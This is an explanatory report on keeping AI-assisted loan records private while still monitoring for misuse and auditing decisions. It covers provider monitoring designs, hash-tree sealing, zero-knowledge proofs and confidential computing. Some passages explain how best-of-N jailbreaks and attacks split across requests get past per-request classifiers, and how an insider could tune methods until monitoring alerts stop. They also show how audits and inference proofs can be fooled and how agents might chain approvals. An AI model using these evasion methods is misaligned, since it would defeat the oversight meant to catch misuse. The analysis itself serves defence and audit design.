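Suppose that $p$ is 2% and that the lender keeps files for seven years, so it holds 700,000. The risk of an open store then amounts to an average of 14,000 exposed files a year, although most years would have none and a bad year would expose all 700,000. If each of 200 readers has a 0.1% chance of misusing files in a year, and each misuse involves 50 files, insiders misuse an average of ten files a year. Cutting the number of readers to ten would protect fewer than ten files a year on average, while keeping files for six months instead of seven years would protect 13,000.

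The answer reverses if an employee can copy the whole store. Then $m$ is 700,000, and the 200 readers account for 140,000 files a year on average, ten times as many as the open store. A lender should therefore stop its staff from exporting files in bulk before it worries about whether 20 or 40 of them can open files one at a time. The harm also depends on who reads a file. An employee who looks up the van owner probably knows her, while a stranger who downloads 700,000 files may never look at hers.

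Storing less can also leave the lender unable to explain a refusal, because it can't cite evidence it has deleted. Limiting who can read the records avoids this problem. The records the lender keeps need secure storage and a short list of readers. A provider can keep its staff out by giving customers control of their own storage, but the customers then have to configure it correctly.

### Why nobody knows how often records leak

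These seven cases can't be used to estimate the share of AI systems that leak, because nobody has counted the systems that don't. They also overrepresent faults that outsiders can find. A researcher can scan the internet for open databases, and reporters will write about a large one. Such a scan won't reveal an employee who secretly reads an ex-partner's chats, so the true share of harm from insiders could be well above one in seven.

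Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that Harry scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same Firebase fault in 103 of them. That suggests the fault was common, but the article doesn't explain how he chose the apps, and if he picked ones that looked careless, the rate elsewhere would be lower. The scan also covers only one kind of mistake on one platform, so it wouldn't detect an open Azure container like 302.ai's. Harry lists the affected apps on a public website but removes each one when its developer confirms a fix, so somebody who checks the list today can't tell which apps exposed users' chats last year.

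## Safety monitoring that keeps company staff from reading

A lender that sends loan applications to a model provider has to trust the provider's staff as well as its own. The provider has reason to look at what it receives. A customer, or a thief with a customer's password, may be using its model for fraud or a cyberattack. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on how much a provider must see to catch such misuse. By November both had systems in which software, not employees, reads customers' prompts.

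### Clio, an earlier approach

In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a program that summarises large numbers of conversations so that analysts can see how people use its Claude models without opening anyone's chat. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how it works:

1. A language model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
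2. Software groups conversations on similar topics and drops groups that come from too few people.
3. The model writes a title and a summary for each group, and another check looks for private details that remain.
4. Analysts browse the groups, which the software has sorted into broader and narrower subjects.

To test Clio, Anthropic researchers generated nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier. In real conversations, Clio found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the abuse became visible only when Clio grouped them.

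Clio's privacy depends on a model following instructions and on a minimum group size, and neither guarantees it. Someone who knew roughly what the van owner had asked a chatbot could open dozens of accounts and submit similar questions. Her conversation would then be in a group large enough to meet the minimum, and the group's summary might repeat a detail that only she had supplied.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a similar pipeline with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of conversations that differ in one conversation, and $M$ the method that produces the summaries. For every set $S$ of possible outputs, the method must satisfy

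$$P[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, somebody who thought there was a 10% chance that a particular conversation was in the collection could raise that to at most 23% by studying the summaries.

The same guarantee makes the method a poor way to catch one attacker, because a single conversation can hardly affect the output and so can't be identified from it. These summaries suit a provider that wants to know what its users are doing in general, but stopping an attack means tracing it to an account. Anthropic also left organisations with zero data retention, the subject of the 2026 argument, out of Clio.

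### Misuse that shows only across requests

Zero data retention has always allowed providers to keep some data. Anthropic has to approve each customer for it, makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and retains the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI's safety systems for these customers check each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). After the check, neither company normally has the text to compare with later interactions.

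One attack that exploits this is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Suppose a filter stops 99.5% of the variations. The chance that at least one of 500 gets through is

$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 92\%$$

But a provider could probably notice this without keeping any text. If it retains classifier results, as Anthropic does, hundreds of blocked requests from one account would stand out.

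Attacks made of harmless-looking parts are harder to detect. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A classifier that sees each conversation alone may flag neither, leaving no results to count. This seems to be the better argument for keeping text, and it applies even if the attacker isn't a customer. Anthropic has seen thieves use companies' stolen credentials, and says this is difficult to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour over time.

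### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required every organisation using its most capable models to let prompts and outputs be kept for 30 days. The rule began with Claude Mythos 5, which was limited to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists four later versions, the latest two from 9 November. The rule applied on every platform, so a lender couldn't avoid it by using the model through Amazon or Google, although in those cases the cloud company kept the data. Customers with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for other Claude models. Anthropic also exempted the newest version of its Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

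Retention did not mean that Anthropic's staff could browse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the restrictions:

- By default, no employee can read a retained conversation.
- A person may read one only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it for potential harm.
- Only a small set of approved reviewers may do so.
- A tamper-proof log records each time they open something, and they can't suppress or alter the entry.
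- Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Flagged content can be kept for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The access log makes it harder for staff to read content secretly, but it only records access and doesn't prevent it, and someone has to check the log. Eligible customers can add audit logs of access to their data, which would let them do some of the checking themselves.

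Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under these terms. Lawyers, banks and drug companies often work under rules about who may see privileged documents, non-public financial information or drug safety reports, and these rules may exclude a reviewer at Anthropic. A bank that lets another company store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it would have had to expose its private questions.

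In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. It went ahead because it considered retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most capable models. It agreed with Anthropic that some risks become visible only across multiple interactions, but thought software could look for them without giving its staff access to the text. It called the system Private Safety Processing.

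If the lender used it, its applications would pass through these stages:

1. OpenAI's model processes the application, and the existing checks examine that one request.
2. The prompt and response go into storage that the lender controls. In a second version, which OpenAI was still developing, they go into OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that the lender controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
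3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together.
4. If they find a suspicious pattern, the lender gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity, and uses these to decide whether to act against the account.
5. The lender investigates in its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

The exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse still applies, because US law requires OpenAI and other leading providers to report apparent abuse material.

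The system covers eligible business customers and developers. Consumer ChatGPT users keep their existing data settings, so a person who asks ChatGPT about being refused a loan may have less protection than the lender that refused her.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted that his company had been working on much the same thing. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes his argument that "anomalous activity is much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour". Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November.

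Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 customers with helping to design the safeguards, including the group through which security chiefs of the largest US banks work together. The customers accepted the case for monitoring but objected to Anthropic holding the data. They wanted any human review to be done by their own employees, who were already trained and cleared for the work.

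The 30-day requirement remains, but the customer now keeps the text. In the beta, the lender's prompts and responses move to its own account with a cloud company, under the lender's encryption keys, and Anthropic and the cloud company delete their temporary copies. Jon Turow, who leads the safeguards for these models, told Metz that the cloud service then runs Anthropic's software over the stored text in occasional 15-minute scans (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service for Claude models, the cloud company operates the whole system and the data never leaves its environment.

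If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi says in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that this contains the kind of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The lender's security team uses the ID numbers to find and read the transcripts, then reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert, but Turow said it can't open the related data.

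A buyer should check which of these protections it has switched on. In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. If a lender chose customer-owned storage but not automated review, Anthropic's approved reviewers might still read its flagged applications.

While customers waited for the new system, Anthropic let eligible ones use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. It could withdraw the arrangement, and it still checked each request immediately. Even so, for almost three months Anthropic offered some customers its most capable generally available models without the monitoring it had called essential in August. It may have judged that these customers posed little risk, or that it would lose too many of them. The only reason it has published is that it wanted a smooth transition.

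### Private Inference

Both monitoring systems restrict who can read the stored copy. But a model has to process a prompt to answer it, normally on machines where a provider's engineers might be able to copy the text. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even during processing.

OpenAI plans to offer Private Inference together with Private Safety Processing, which it began rolling out in September. Private Inference uses confidential computing, in which protected hardware is designed to keep a machine's owner from reading the data inside and lets a customer verify which software is running. Apple uses a similar approach for requests that Siri sends to the cloud. OpenAI's safety checks would presumably have to run inside the protected hardware too, since otherwise they would need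 a readable copy of the data outside it.

Only a small group of companies has access. OpenAI has not disclosed how it implemented the system, who is testing it, when it will launch or what it will cost, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Design | Where the text is stored | Who holds the keys | What scans the text | Who gets an alert | Can the provider's staff read it? |
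|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on some platforms | The company storing it; eligible customers can use their own keys | Automated systems, across requests | Anthropic | Yes, approved reviewers can, and a log records each access |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | The customer | OpenAI's automated systems, across requests | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | No, unless the customer shares it; flagged images of suspected child abuse are an exception |
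| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, for 30 days | The customer | Anthropic's software, which the cloud company operates on some platforms | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the text | No, with fully automated review |
| Private Inference | Protects text during processing; storage is a separate choice | Not disclosed | Private Safety Processing, used alongside it | As for Private Safety Processing | OpenAI intends that they can't, even during processing |

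### How much the software catches

Neither company has published what share of attacks its software detects, or how that compares with what its own reviewers could find in retained text. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell whether this monitoring protects customers' privacy without reducing safety. Anthropic concedes that human review of flags still helps to confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms.

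A company could make the comparison by hiding, say, 200 staged attacks in invented traffic. One team would get the software's alerts and the full text, and another would get only what a provider sees under the new systems. If the first team stopped 150 attacks and the second 140, most people would accept the loss. If the second stopped only 60, meeting the banks' demands would appear to let many more attacks through.

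Attacks spread over several customers may be the hardest to catch. Anthropic justified its June rule partly by the need to connect activity across accounts, and OpenAI warns of people who coordinate across them. A thief could steal credentials from two banks, then use one bank's account to look for weaknesses and the other's to write the attack. Each bank would hold half the evidence under its own keys. To connect the halves, the scanning software would have to carry some information from one store to the other, and neither company has explained whether it does. The new design loses part of the purpose of retention unless the software shares this information, but the banks will want to know what leaves their storage if it does.

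The retention period also limits monitoring. If an attacker waits five weeks between the two stages, the first will no longer be in a 30-day store when the second occurs. This was also true when Anthropic kept the text.

The software may also improve more slowly if its makers can't see its mistakes. Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on customers' data under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. It must therefore learn from other traffic, invented cases and customers' reports, which can include false alarms but not attacks that both the customer and the software missed.

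### Alerts the provider can't check

OpenAI has published little about how it will handle false alarms, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* points out. They could easily outnumber the real ones. Suppose the lender runs 100,000 sessions a year, five of which belong to attacks. The software flags four of the five, and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. That makes 204 alerts, of which

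$$\frac{4}{4 + 200} \approx 2\%$$

are real. Banks may do worse than this, because their security teams test their own defences, and such work looks very much like an attack.

Before the new systems, a reviewer at the provider could have read the 204 transcripts and dismissed most of them. Now the provider sees only 204 labels. It can suspend the lender because of a label that is usually wrong, or believe the lender. A lender that loses access to a system it uses every day will probably offer the transcripts to get it back. The provider's staff will then have applicants' bank statements that the lender agreed to share without the applicants' permission.

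Accepting the customer's word works well when the attacker is a thief, because the customer also wants to catch him, but badly when the customer or someone on its security team is responsible. That person could report every alert as a false alarm. They would also learn which of their sessions the software had flagged, and could change their methods until the alerts stopped. Both companies limit their systems to eligible organisations, which should keep out many criminals but not a dishonest employee at an eligible bank.

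### The work that moves to the customer

Anthropic doesn't charge for its safeguards, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data. Turow expects these fees to be immaterial. Staff time may cost more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says regulated firms must now staff the alert queue themselves. At an hour per alert, the lender in the example would spend about 200 hours a year on alerts. It would also need people on call, because a misbehaving agent can do a lot of damage overnight. An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert.

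If the software flags the van owner's application, someone on the lender's security team will read it and see her clinic payments, which that person had no reason to see before. The phrase "no human review" may suggest to her more privacy than she gets, because it means only that nobody at Anthropic reads the application.

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the lender also stores 30 days of prompts and responses, which it may not have kept before. These cover about 8,200 applications at any time and sit in a cloud account that the lender must configure correctly. The provider can still call this zero data retention because it keeps nothing itself. The extra copy matters less for a lender that already logs its decisions and will have to keep logs for six months under the AI Act, as long as it protects both the logs and the copy.

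Courts could demand the copy on a customer's servers. OpenAI said the order to preserve ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI never had their data. Now those customers hold logs themselves, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could obtain them in a lawsuit against the AI company.

### Whether outsiders can verify the claims

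A customer can check part of the arrangement. If the text sits in the lender's own account, the lender's audit log should show when the scanning software opened it, and the lender can withdraw the key. The lender could also arrange with the provider to run a harmless simulated attack, spread over several sessions, and see whether an alert arrives. It would learn more about detection from a few dozen such trials than from what either company has published.

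The lender can't see what the software does with the text after decrypting it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's software must decrypt and read the data wherever it is stored, so a promise that employees can't see the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. The provider could also end the scheme's privacy without moving any data out of the customer's storage, for example by updating the software to include three sentences of the flagged transcript in each alert.

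Anthropic published a technical white paper on the security of its June retention rule. By late November, OpenAI had begun rolling out Private Safety Processing but did not seem to have published the white paper it had promised for September. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design by early September, and there is no sign of one since. They also have not disclosed the exact criteria their software uses to identify attacks. They have some reason to keep the criteria secret, since attackers could read them too, but an outside auditor could examine them in confidence.

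Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that encryption and confidential computing can give stronger guarantees than a company's policy, and that others can audit them. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali also lists problems these systems still have to handle, including appeals, incidents and software updates. In each case, someone at the provider may need to see or change something the system was designed to keep out of reach. Until the companies publish rules for these cases, a bank's lawyers can examine little more than the companies' promises.

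## Audits that open only part of the record

An auditor can read a few hundred of the lender's 100,000 files to find out whether its system often makes mistakes. Software can answer many questions about the other files without showing them to anyone. Some ways of doing this take almost no computing time, while others may take half an hour for a single decision.

### How many files an auditor has to open

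Suppose that a share $f$ of decisions are faulty and that the auditor notices a share $d$ of the faults in the files she opens. If she picks $n$ files at random, her chance of finding at least one fault is $1-(1-fd)^n$. For a 95% chance she needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1 - fd)}$$

If 1% of decisions are faulty and an auditor never misses a fault in the files she opens, she must open 299 randomly chosen files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty decision ($\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99$, rounded up).

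| Faulty decisions | Faults she notices | Files to open | Reading time at ten minutes a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1% | Half | 598 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 0.1% | Half | 5,990 | 998 hours |

The rows with "half" are the more realistic ones, given how many wrong answers the people checking web agents missed.

Reading 299 files exposes only 0.3% of applicants. If the auditor makes no mistakes and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 1%, though that could still mean hundreds of wrong decisions a year. If she finds a fault, she has a reason to look for its cause and perhaps open similar files. Sampling doesn't correct faults in unopened files, and comparing approval rates between two groups can take thousands of files.

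Random samples are bad at finding rare faults. If the system mixes up two applicants with the same name ten times a year, a random sample of 299 files has about a 3% chance of including at least one of those cases. The auditor would have to open about 25,900 files to raise that to 95%.

Clustered faults are a problem mainly for auditors who save effort by drawing files from only a few days. Suppose a bad software update spoils every decision on three of the year's 250 working days, about 1,200 decisions in all. A random sample of 299 files from the whole year has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. But if the lender stores its files by day, and the auditor picks ten days and opens 30 files from each, the chance falls to 12%.

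A sample can also contain too few people from a small group. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) designed a way for a US bank to show its examiner whether a credit model approves white and nonwhite applicants at different rates. When they tried it on real mortgage data from 2022, their first batch had 64 applicants, 12 of them nonwhite, and the measured gap was far from the true one. The batch was too small. They attribute the low number of nonwhite applicants to chance, but a batch of 64 would be expected to contain 12, because 18.8% of the applicants in their data were nonwhite. An auditor who is worried about applicants with an illness should set a minimum number of their files to open.

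An audit sample of any size is unreliable if the lender can rewrite the chosen files before handing them over. The lender therefore has to lock the contents of all its records before the auditor chooses which files to open.

### Sealing the records with a hash tree

The lender can fix its records with commitments, the cryptographic fingerprints that Kroll and colleagues proposed. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the two properties that a commitment needs. It must be *hiding*, so that nobody can learn the record from the commitment, and *binding*, so that the lender can't later produce a different record that fits. For 100,000 records it works like this:

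1. The lender's software generates a long random value for each record and stores the two together.
2. It joins the random value to the record and puts them through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit of the record gives a completely different fingerprint.
3. It hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint is left. This is the root of the *hash tree*.
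4. The lender publishes the root or deposits it with a regulator.
5. The auditor picks record numbers at random. For each one, the lender hands over the record, its random value and the other fingerprints on the path to the root.
6. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the published one.

A tree with 17 levels has room for $2^{17}$ = 131,072 records, so the auditor needs about 17 fingerprints to check one record. At 32 bytes each, they total 544 bytes.

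The random value keeps neighbouring records confidential. One of the 17 fingerprints belongs to the next record in the tree, which may be about a stranger. If that record contained only "probable long-term illness: yes" or "no", anyone with the fingerprint could hash both versions and see which one matched. A date of birth would take about 36,500 guesses, which a computer can make in an instant. Hashing a 256-bit random value with the record makes guessing infeasible. Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that hashes alone don't keep such short entries confidential. The size of a stored record can also reveal information, since a large one may contain long clinical notes. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) therefore makes every item of evidence the same length.

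Sealing records takes little time. Beshane built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro, and checking that a record belonged to it took about 4 microseconds. Waiting until each record was safely on disk before returning the decision cut the speed from about 27,000 records a second to about 240, which is still far more than a lender with 400 applications a day needs. If the lender's system doesn't wait, a crash could erase the only record of a refusal that the applicant has already received.

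A matching root shows that nobody altered the record after the lender sealed it, but the record may still be wrong. If the model read the wrong month's income, the sealed record contains that mistake and the root still matches.

The tree may also be incomplete. Beshane points out that an operator can leave out records before sealing, or show different roots to different people. To guard against missing records, the lender could give every applicant a signed receipt with her decision, and she could later demand the matching record. The auditor can also compare the number of records with a count the lender doesn't control, such as the number of credit reports the credit bureau billed it for. Publishing the root where everyone can see it guards against the operator showing different roots to different people.

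Records can go missing without any dishonesty. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports tests in which a log silently lost 9.7% of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.3% when eight did. A hash tree built from the surviving records would have passed every check.

The log may never have contained what the auditor needs, either. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects that showed some concern for matters such as fairness and privacy, and found that their logs left out measures of fairness, privacy and the reasons for a prediction.

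### Proving a computation without revealing its data

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. For example, the lender might run its model on applications it had already sealed and prove that the approval rate for people with clinic payments was 5 percentage points lower than for others. The auditor would learn the gap without seeing anyone's application.

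The lender's software rewrites the computation as a list of equations, one for each small step, and commits to all the numbers in them. Checking every equation would take too long and reveal the data, so the auditor's software sends random challenges instead. In a common method called sumcheck, each challenge halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a million terms ($2^{20}$) takes 20 rounds.

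In each round the lender has to answer with a polynomial, a formula such as $3x^2 + 2x + 7$. Two different polynomials of degree $k$ can agree at no more than $k$ points, so if the auditor picks one of $p$ possible points at random, a false answer passes the round with probability at most $k/p$. With $k = 2$ and $p$ around $2^{254}$, the lender has practically no chance of passing with a false answer, even over many rounds. Random numbers mixed into the answers keep them from revealing the hidden data.

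Making the proof takes the most computation. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured several systems that prove what a language model computed. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) report times for smaller models. *FairZK* (2025) proves a measure of fairness from the model's weights and summary figures about its inputs, without running the model on anyone's file.

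| What the proof covers | Model | Time to make the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap among 32,768 mortgage applicants | Formula with four inputs | 32 proofs of about 4 seconds each | Uddin and colleagues |
| Fairness, from weights and summary figures | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | *FairZK* |
| A run of a tiny language model | nanoGPT, 0.25 million parameters | 14 seconds on a laptop | *Jolt Atlas* |
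| 16 tokens of text | GPT-2 small, medium and large | 104, 222 and 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| 1,024 tokens of text | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 21 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| 2,048 tokens of text | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | About 25.5 minutes | Xia and colleagues |

The tests used different machines and security settings, so the table can't show which system is fastest. The last figure is an estimate based on one of the model's 32 layers, which took 47.8 seconds to prove. Proving a layer took between 249 and 341 times as long as running it normally. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less.

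At 25.5 minutes each, proofs for all 100,000 loan decisions would take five graphics processors almost a year. Proofs for a sample of 299 would take one processor a little over five days. But the 25.5-minute figure covers only reading 2,048 tokens of text. Three months of bank statements may well exceed that length, and a model that also writes a long reasoning trace needs a longer proof.

*DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days, assuming every token needs its own proof. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list one company's claim to prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 38 seconds. The claim comes from a company blog post and has not been peer-reviewed. If independent tests confirm it, proving time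 will no longer be the main objection to these proofs.

Anyone who accepts a proof has to trust the mathematics, the software, and whoever decided what the proof should cover, but not the lender's staff or a chip maker. In one version of the software that Xia and colleagues tested, a proof still passed after somebody changed the model's weights, because the code didn't tie the proof to the weights. They also cite an attack in which a provider chooses a large model's weights so that the model does no more than a much smaller one, and can then give a valid proof that it ran the large model.

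A correct proof can also mislead because of the data it covers. Luck and colleagues trained models that were over 99% accurate on the auditor's test data and under 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. This is possible when the company sees the test data before it commits to a model. They reviewed nine published auditing methods and found six at least partly vulnerable. The lender should therefore commit to its model first, and the auditor should then test it on cases the lender hasn't seen.

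Uddin and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own design. The examiner publishes a random number that determines which applications the bank must use, but the bank could remove unfavorable applications from the pool beforehand. They propose that the bank commit to the whole pool when it files its mandatory reports, though they haven't built this part.

Their experiment also shows why somebody may still have to look at the data. One of the 32 proofs kept failing because a single application had an absurd loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code that nobody had removed. After the researchers capped extreme values, the approval gap in their full test data fell from 9.1 to 6.5 percentage points, and the proofs gave a gap of 6.2 points. If the bad value hadn't happened to break a proof, the bank could have sent its examiner a valid proof of the wrong gap.

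### Proving only random parts

A provider can save most of the time an audit takes by committing to the whole computation but having only random parts of it checked. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider seal every number the model computed. The customer then picks a random path back from the answer to the input and checks the arithmetic along it. The provider's part takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

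This method gives a weaker guarantee. It mainly detects a provider that has swapped in a model with clearly different behaviour, and it reveals some of the model's internal values. The researchers' forgery attempts all failed, but a cleverer one might succeed.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies full proofs to a random selection of a model's layers, and includes a test on a model with 70 billion parameters. That test was a single run. To see why checking a few layers might be enough, suppose that a provider cheats in one of 80 layers on every request, and the customer has it prove eight layers chosen at random. The customer has a 10% chance of catching it on one request, but over 30 requests the chance is

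$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

An audit that opens only part of the record works well against a provider that uses a cheaper model for everyone to save money, but it would probably miss one that interfered only with the van owner's application.

### Running the audit in protected hardware

Confidential computing, which the model companies are adopting to keep prompts from their own staff, can also keep applicants' files from an auditor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the hardware. It encrypts the program's memory so that even the machine's operating system can't read it, and it records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Checking that fingerprint from outside is called *remote attestation*. For an audit of the lender:

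1. The lender and the auditor agree on a program that compares approval rates, and both inspect its code.
2. The protected machine loads the program. The processor signs a report containing the program's fingerprint, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code she inspected.
4. The lender releases the key to its encrypted files only to that program.
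5. The program reads the files and returns the approval rates, and nothing else.

This takes far less computing time than a zero-knowledge proof. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports that models on Nvidia's H100 processors handled 4% to 8% less text in a given time. At that rate, an hour's work takes three to five minutes longer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the loss on newer B200 processors at 1% to 3% with careful configuration, but at 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, though they published the high one too. At these speeds, the lender could run the comparison on all 100,000 files instead of a sample.

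The auditor has to trust the chip maker, its signature-checking service, and the program. Uddin and colleagues mention Foreshadow and Plundervolt, two attacks that broke the protection on earlier Intel processors. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety tests this way and also acknowledges that the method depends on the hardware makers. This trust seems reasonable for most lenders, because a chip maker has little reason to help a lender hide how it treats sick applicants. An auditor who suspected a government of tampering with the hardware might prefer to pay for the proof.

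Neither method limits what the answers themselves reveal. Suppose an auditor asks how many people in a group of 500 have the label "probable long-term illness", and then asks the same about the group without the van owner. If the count falls from 41 to 40, the auditor knows the van owner has the label. The program should therefore refuse questions about small groups and about groups that differ by only a few people, or add random noise to its answers.

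### Permission to open the rest

Some investigations need a person to read a file. *Separation of duties* means no one employee can both request and approve a sensitive action, such as opening one. Accountants have long relied on it, and Jing notes that the US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, requires it. The catalogue also requires organisations to protect audit records from alteration and deletion.

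At the lender, a complaints employee could ask to open the van owner's file, giving the complaint number as the reason. Someone outside the lending department would approve the request for that file alone, and the permission would expire after, say, two days. Jing cites draft guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that recommends similar limits for AI agents, with a stated purpose, a narrow scope and an end date for each permission. An auditor can then compare the stated purpose with what the employee did.

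Suppose ten employees can request files, five others can approve requests, and each has a 0.1% chance of being dishonest in a given year. The chance of at least one dishonest requester is about 1%, but the chance of also having a dishonest approver is only

$$(1 - 0.999^{10})(1 - 0.999^{5}) \approx 0.005\%$$

or about one in 20,000. The true risk is higher, because a dishonest employee would probably give an honest but busy colleague a plausible reason. An approver who gives each request ten seconds will let most of them through. A lender that uses AI agents to approve requests has a further problem, which Jing also raises: agents may be able to get approval by passing requests through one another.

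So an auditor should check the access log as well. If the lender grants 2,000 requests a year and 1% of them give false reasons, an auditor who compares 299 entries with the complaints they mention has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false reason. If the lender deposits this log's root outside the company, neither requesters nor approvers can later alter an entry unnoticed.

The access log is sensitive too. Anyone who sees the entry "van owner's file, complaint about health discrimination" learns that the van owner may be ill. The lender can record a complaint number instead of a description, and it should log who reads the access log. That second log could need its own log, and so on, but two levels are probably enough if an outside auditor reviews the second. None of these papers measured how much such rules reduce snooping by staff.

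### Questions that only her file can answer

The lender can answer some of the van owner's questions without anyone reading her file, and it can answer more of them this way if it seals each entry in a record separately. With 20 entries per applicant, the tree would hold two million fingerprints, and a proof would need 21 of them instead of 17. The lender could then show her how long the loan officer spent on her case without revealing anything else to the person handling her complaint.

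| Question | Does a person have to open her file? |
|---|---|
| Did anyone alter her record after the refusal? | No. Software can recompute the fingerprint. |
| How long did the loan officer spend on it? | Only that entry. |
| Did the approved version of the model produce the 7%? | No, if the lender kept the inputs and the model company cooperates. |
| Does the system refuse people with clinic payments more often? | No. Software can compare thousands of files. |
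| Would she have got the loan without the clinic payments? | No, but the answer reveals that she had some. |
| Did the model read the right month's income? | Usually. Someone has to compare it with the bank statements. |
| Did the old letter deserve to count against her? | Yes. |
| Were the clinic bills hers or her mother's? | Yes, and the file may not contain the answer. |
| Should she get the loan after all? | Yes, unless another loan officer assesses a new application. |

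Software can check whether the lender followed a rule written beforehand. It is much less useful when the dispute is about what a letter meant or whether the rule should have applied to her. A proof that the approved model gave her 7% would not help her if the model had treated her mother's illness as her own.

To answer those questions, one complaints officer needs to read one file, with a second employee's approval and an entry in the log. The van owner should also read it, as the GDPR allows. She already knows most of what is in it and can say at once whose clinic bills they are.
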